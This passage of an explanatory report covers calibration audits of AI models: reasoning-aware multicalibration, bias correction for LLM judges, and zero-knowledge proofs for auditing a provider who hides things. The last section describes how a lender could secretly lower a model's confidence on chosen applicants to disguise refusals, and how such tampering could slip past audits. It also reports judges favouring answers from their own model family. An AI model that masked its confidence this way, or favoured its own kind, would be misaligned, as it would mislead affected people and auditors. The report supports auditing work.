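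*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a real case that closely resembles the legal example at the start of this section. It examines answers about computer security from Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, after calibrating the model's confidence by topic. Among answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%.

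When they split these answers by how the model had reasoned, confidence no longer matched accuracy. The model was right 50.0% of the time when its reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% of the time when it hadn't. Its average confidence was about 76% in both groups. The groups are small, with 53 answers in the more accurate one and, judging by the percentages, 34 in the other, but the difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance.

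Fedorova and colleagues therefore add reasoning groups to the topic groups. Another language model reads each reasoning trace and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A program then repeatedly finds the group and confidence level where a correction would lower the Brier score most, and applies that correction. The table gives Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks.

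| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, and calibration within topics stayed about as good. But ordinary histogram binning produced most of the total improvement, so a developer who has done no calibration yet should start there.

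Reasoning groups alone beat topic groups on three of the four benchmarks. They also improved calibration within topics, even though the corrections did not use the topic. One reason is that histogram binning without groups left similar errors across topics. In six MMLU topics, among answers with an initial confidence of 90% or more, the binned confidence was too high where the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low where it did not.

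The method needs only a stable statistical link between features of the written reasoning and errors in the confidence. It does not assume that the reasoning shows how the model really reached its answer. Training could break that link, so Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected confidence as a reward. The method also needs labelled answers that resemble those the model will give in use, and each set of corrections worked best on the benchmark it came from.

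### Calibrating language models that act as judges

Auditors who can't pay people to label enough answers often use a second language model as a judge, as Choi and colleagues did. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges tend to favor answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers from their own model family. Each bias is a calibration error in a group. For example, a judge that favors length is overconfident that people will prefer the longer answer.

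The method, CallM, starts from the judge's stated confidence that the first answer is better and a numerical summary of how the two answers' texts differ. A program searches these inputs for groups where the confidence doesn't match human preferences and corrects it there, without needing a list of biases to look for. The main tests used a 30-billion-parameter judge on five sets of human preferences.

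| Bias | Median reduction with CallM | Best median reduction with earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% |
| Length | 60% | 22% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% |

CallM also raised the judge's accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average. The earlier methods in the table mostly target a single bias, and some use no labels, so they were at a disadvantage. But CallM also beat ordinary recalibration methods that used the same labels, in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

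Telling the program which groups to check helped further, roughly halving the remaining length bias on a large set of safety questions. This agrees with a theorem in the paper that a bias can survive if the summary of the answers fails to capture both the group and the judge's errors in it. An auditor who suspects a particular bias should therefore tell the program to check for it.

All these figures measure disagreement with human raters. If the raters themselves favor long answers, a perfectly calibrated judge will too.

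### When the provider has a reason to misreport

So far this report has assumed that the model's provider has no reason to hide anything. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. If the lender's model abstains when its confidence is low, the lender can call these applicants "uncertain" and send them through a long review. A provider can lower a model's confidence on chosen cases without reducing its accuracy, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the change.

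An audit of calibration can find artificially lowered confidence, because the model's predictions in the affected cases are right far more often than their confidence implies. But the provider may refuse to reveal the model, and an auditor who only asks for confidence scores can't tell whether they came from the model customers use.

*Confidential Guardian* solves this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

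1. The auditor chooses a reference dataset with known answers and a limit on the calibration error.
2. The provider commits to a model, which fixes its weights without showing them.
3. For each reference case, the provider proves that this model produced the confidence score.
4. The provider proves that it sorted the cases into bins correctly and added up the confidence and the right answers in each.
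5. The auditor learns only whether the gap in every bin is below the limit.

The calibration test exposes the manipulation. Proving that the scores came from the model would not be enough, because a manipulated model really does produce low scores. Rabanser and colleagues tried the method on five datasets.

| Data | Share of cases affected | ECE before | ECE after | Gap in the affected bin | Proof time per case |
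|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.033 seconds |
| Small images (CIFAR-100) | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | under 333 seconds |
| Faces, by age | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 seconds |
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 seconds |

Manipulation at least doubled ECE in every case and changed accuracy by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The right limit on ECE depends on the task. The manipulated income model had a lower ECE than the unmanipulated image classifier, so an auditor needs to know what ECE an unmanipulated model would have on the same data.

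The rise in ECE may also overstate how easy detection is. If only the affected 1% of the small images had changed, ECE on the small images could have risen by at most 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. Either the manipulation also changed the model's confidence on other images, or the test data contained more affected images than the stated 1%. A manipulation with fewer side effects would raise ECE less and be harder to detect.

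The audit is quick for small models. A reference set of 1,000 loans would take about seven minutes. For the face classifier, a 50-layer network, 1,000 cases would take almost four days and require 1.27 terabytes of communication. Large language models have far more weights, so this form of the audit is impractical for them.

The main weakness is the reference dataset. If it contains few of the affected cases, the bins look normal. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, detection got worse as they removed more of those cases. An auditor who doesn't know whom the lender wants to turn away may not know whom to include. The provider could supply the data more cheaply, but the auditor would then have to trust the provider to include the people it may be mistreating.

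Overconfidence in other cases at the same confidence level can also hide the affected group's underconfidence, just as the tax answers offset the contract answers in the legal example. Checking the gap within each group would prevent this for every group the auditor thinks to check, but it requires enough reference cases from each.

A failed audit doesn't prove that the miscalibration was deliberate. Models built in good faith are often miscalibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.
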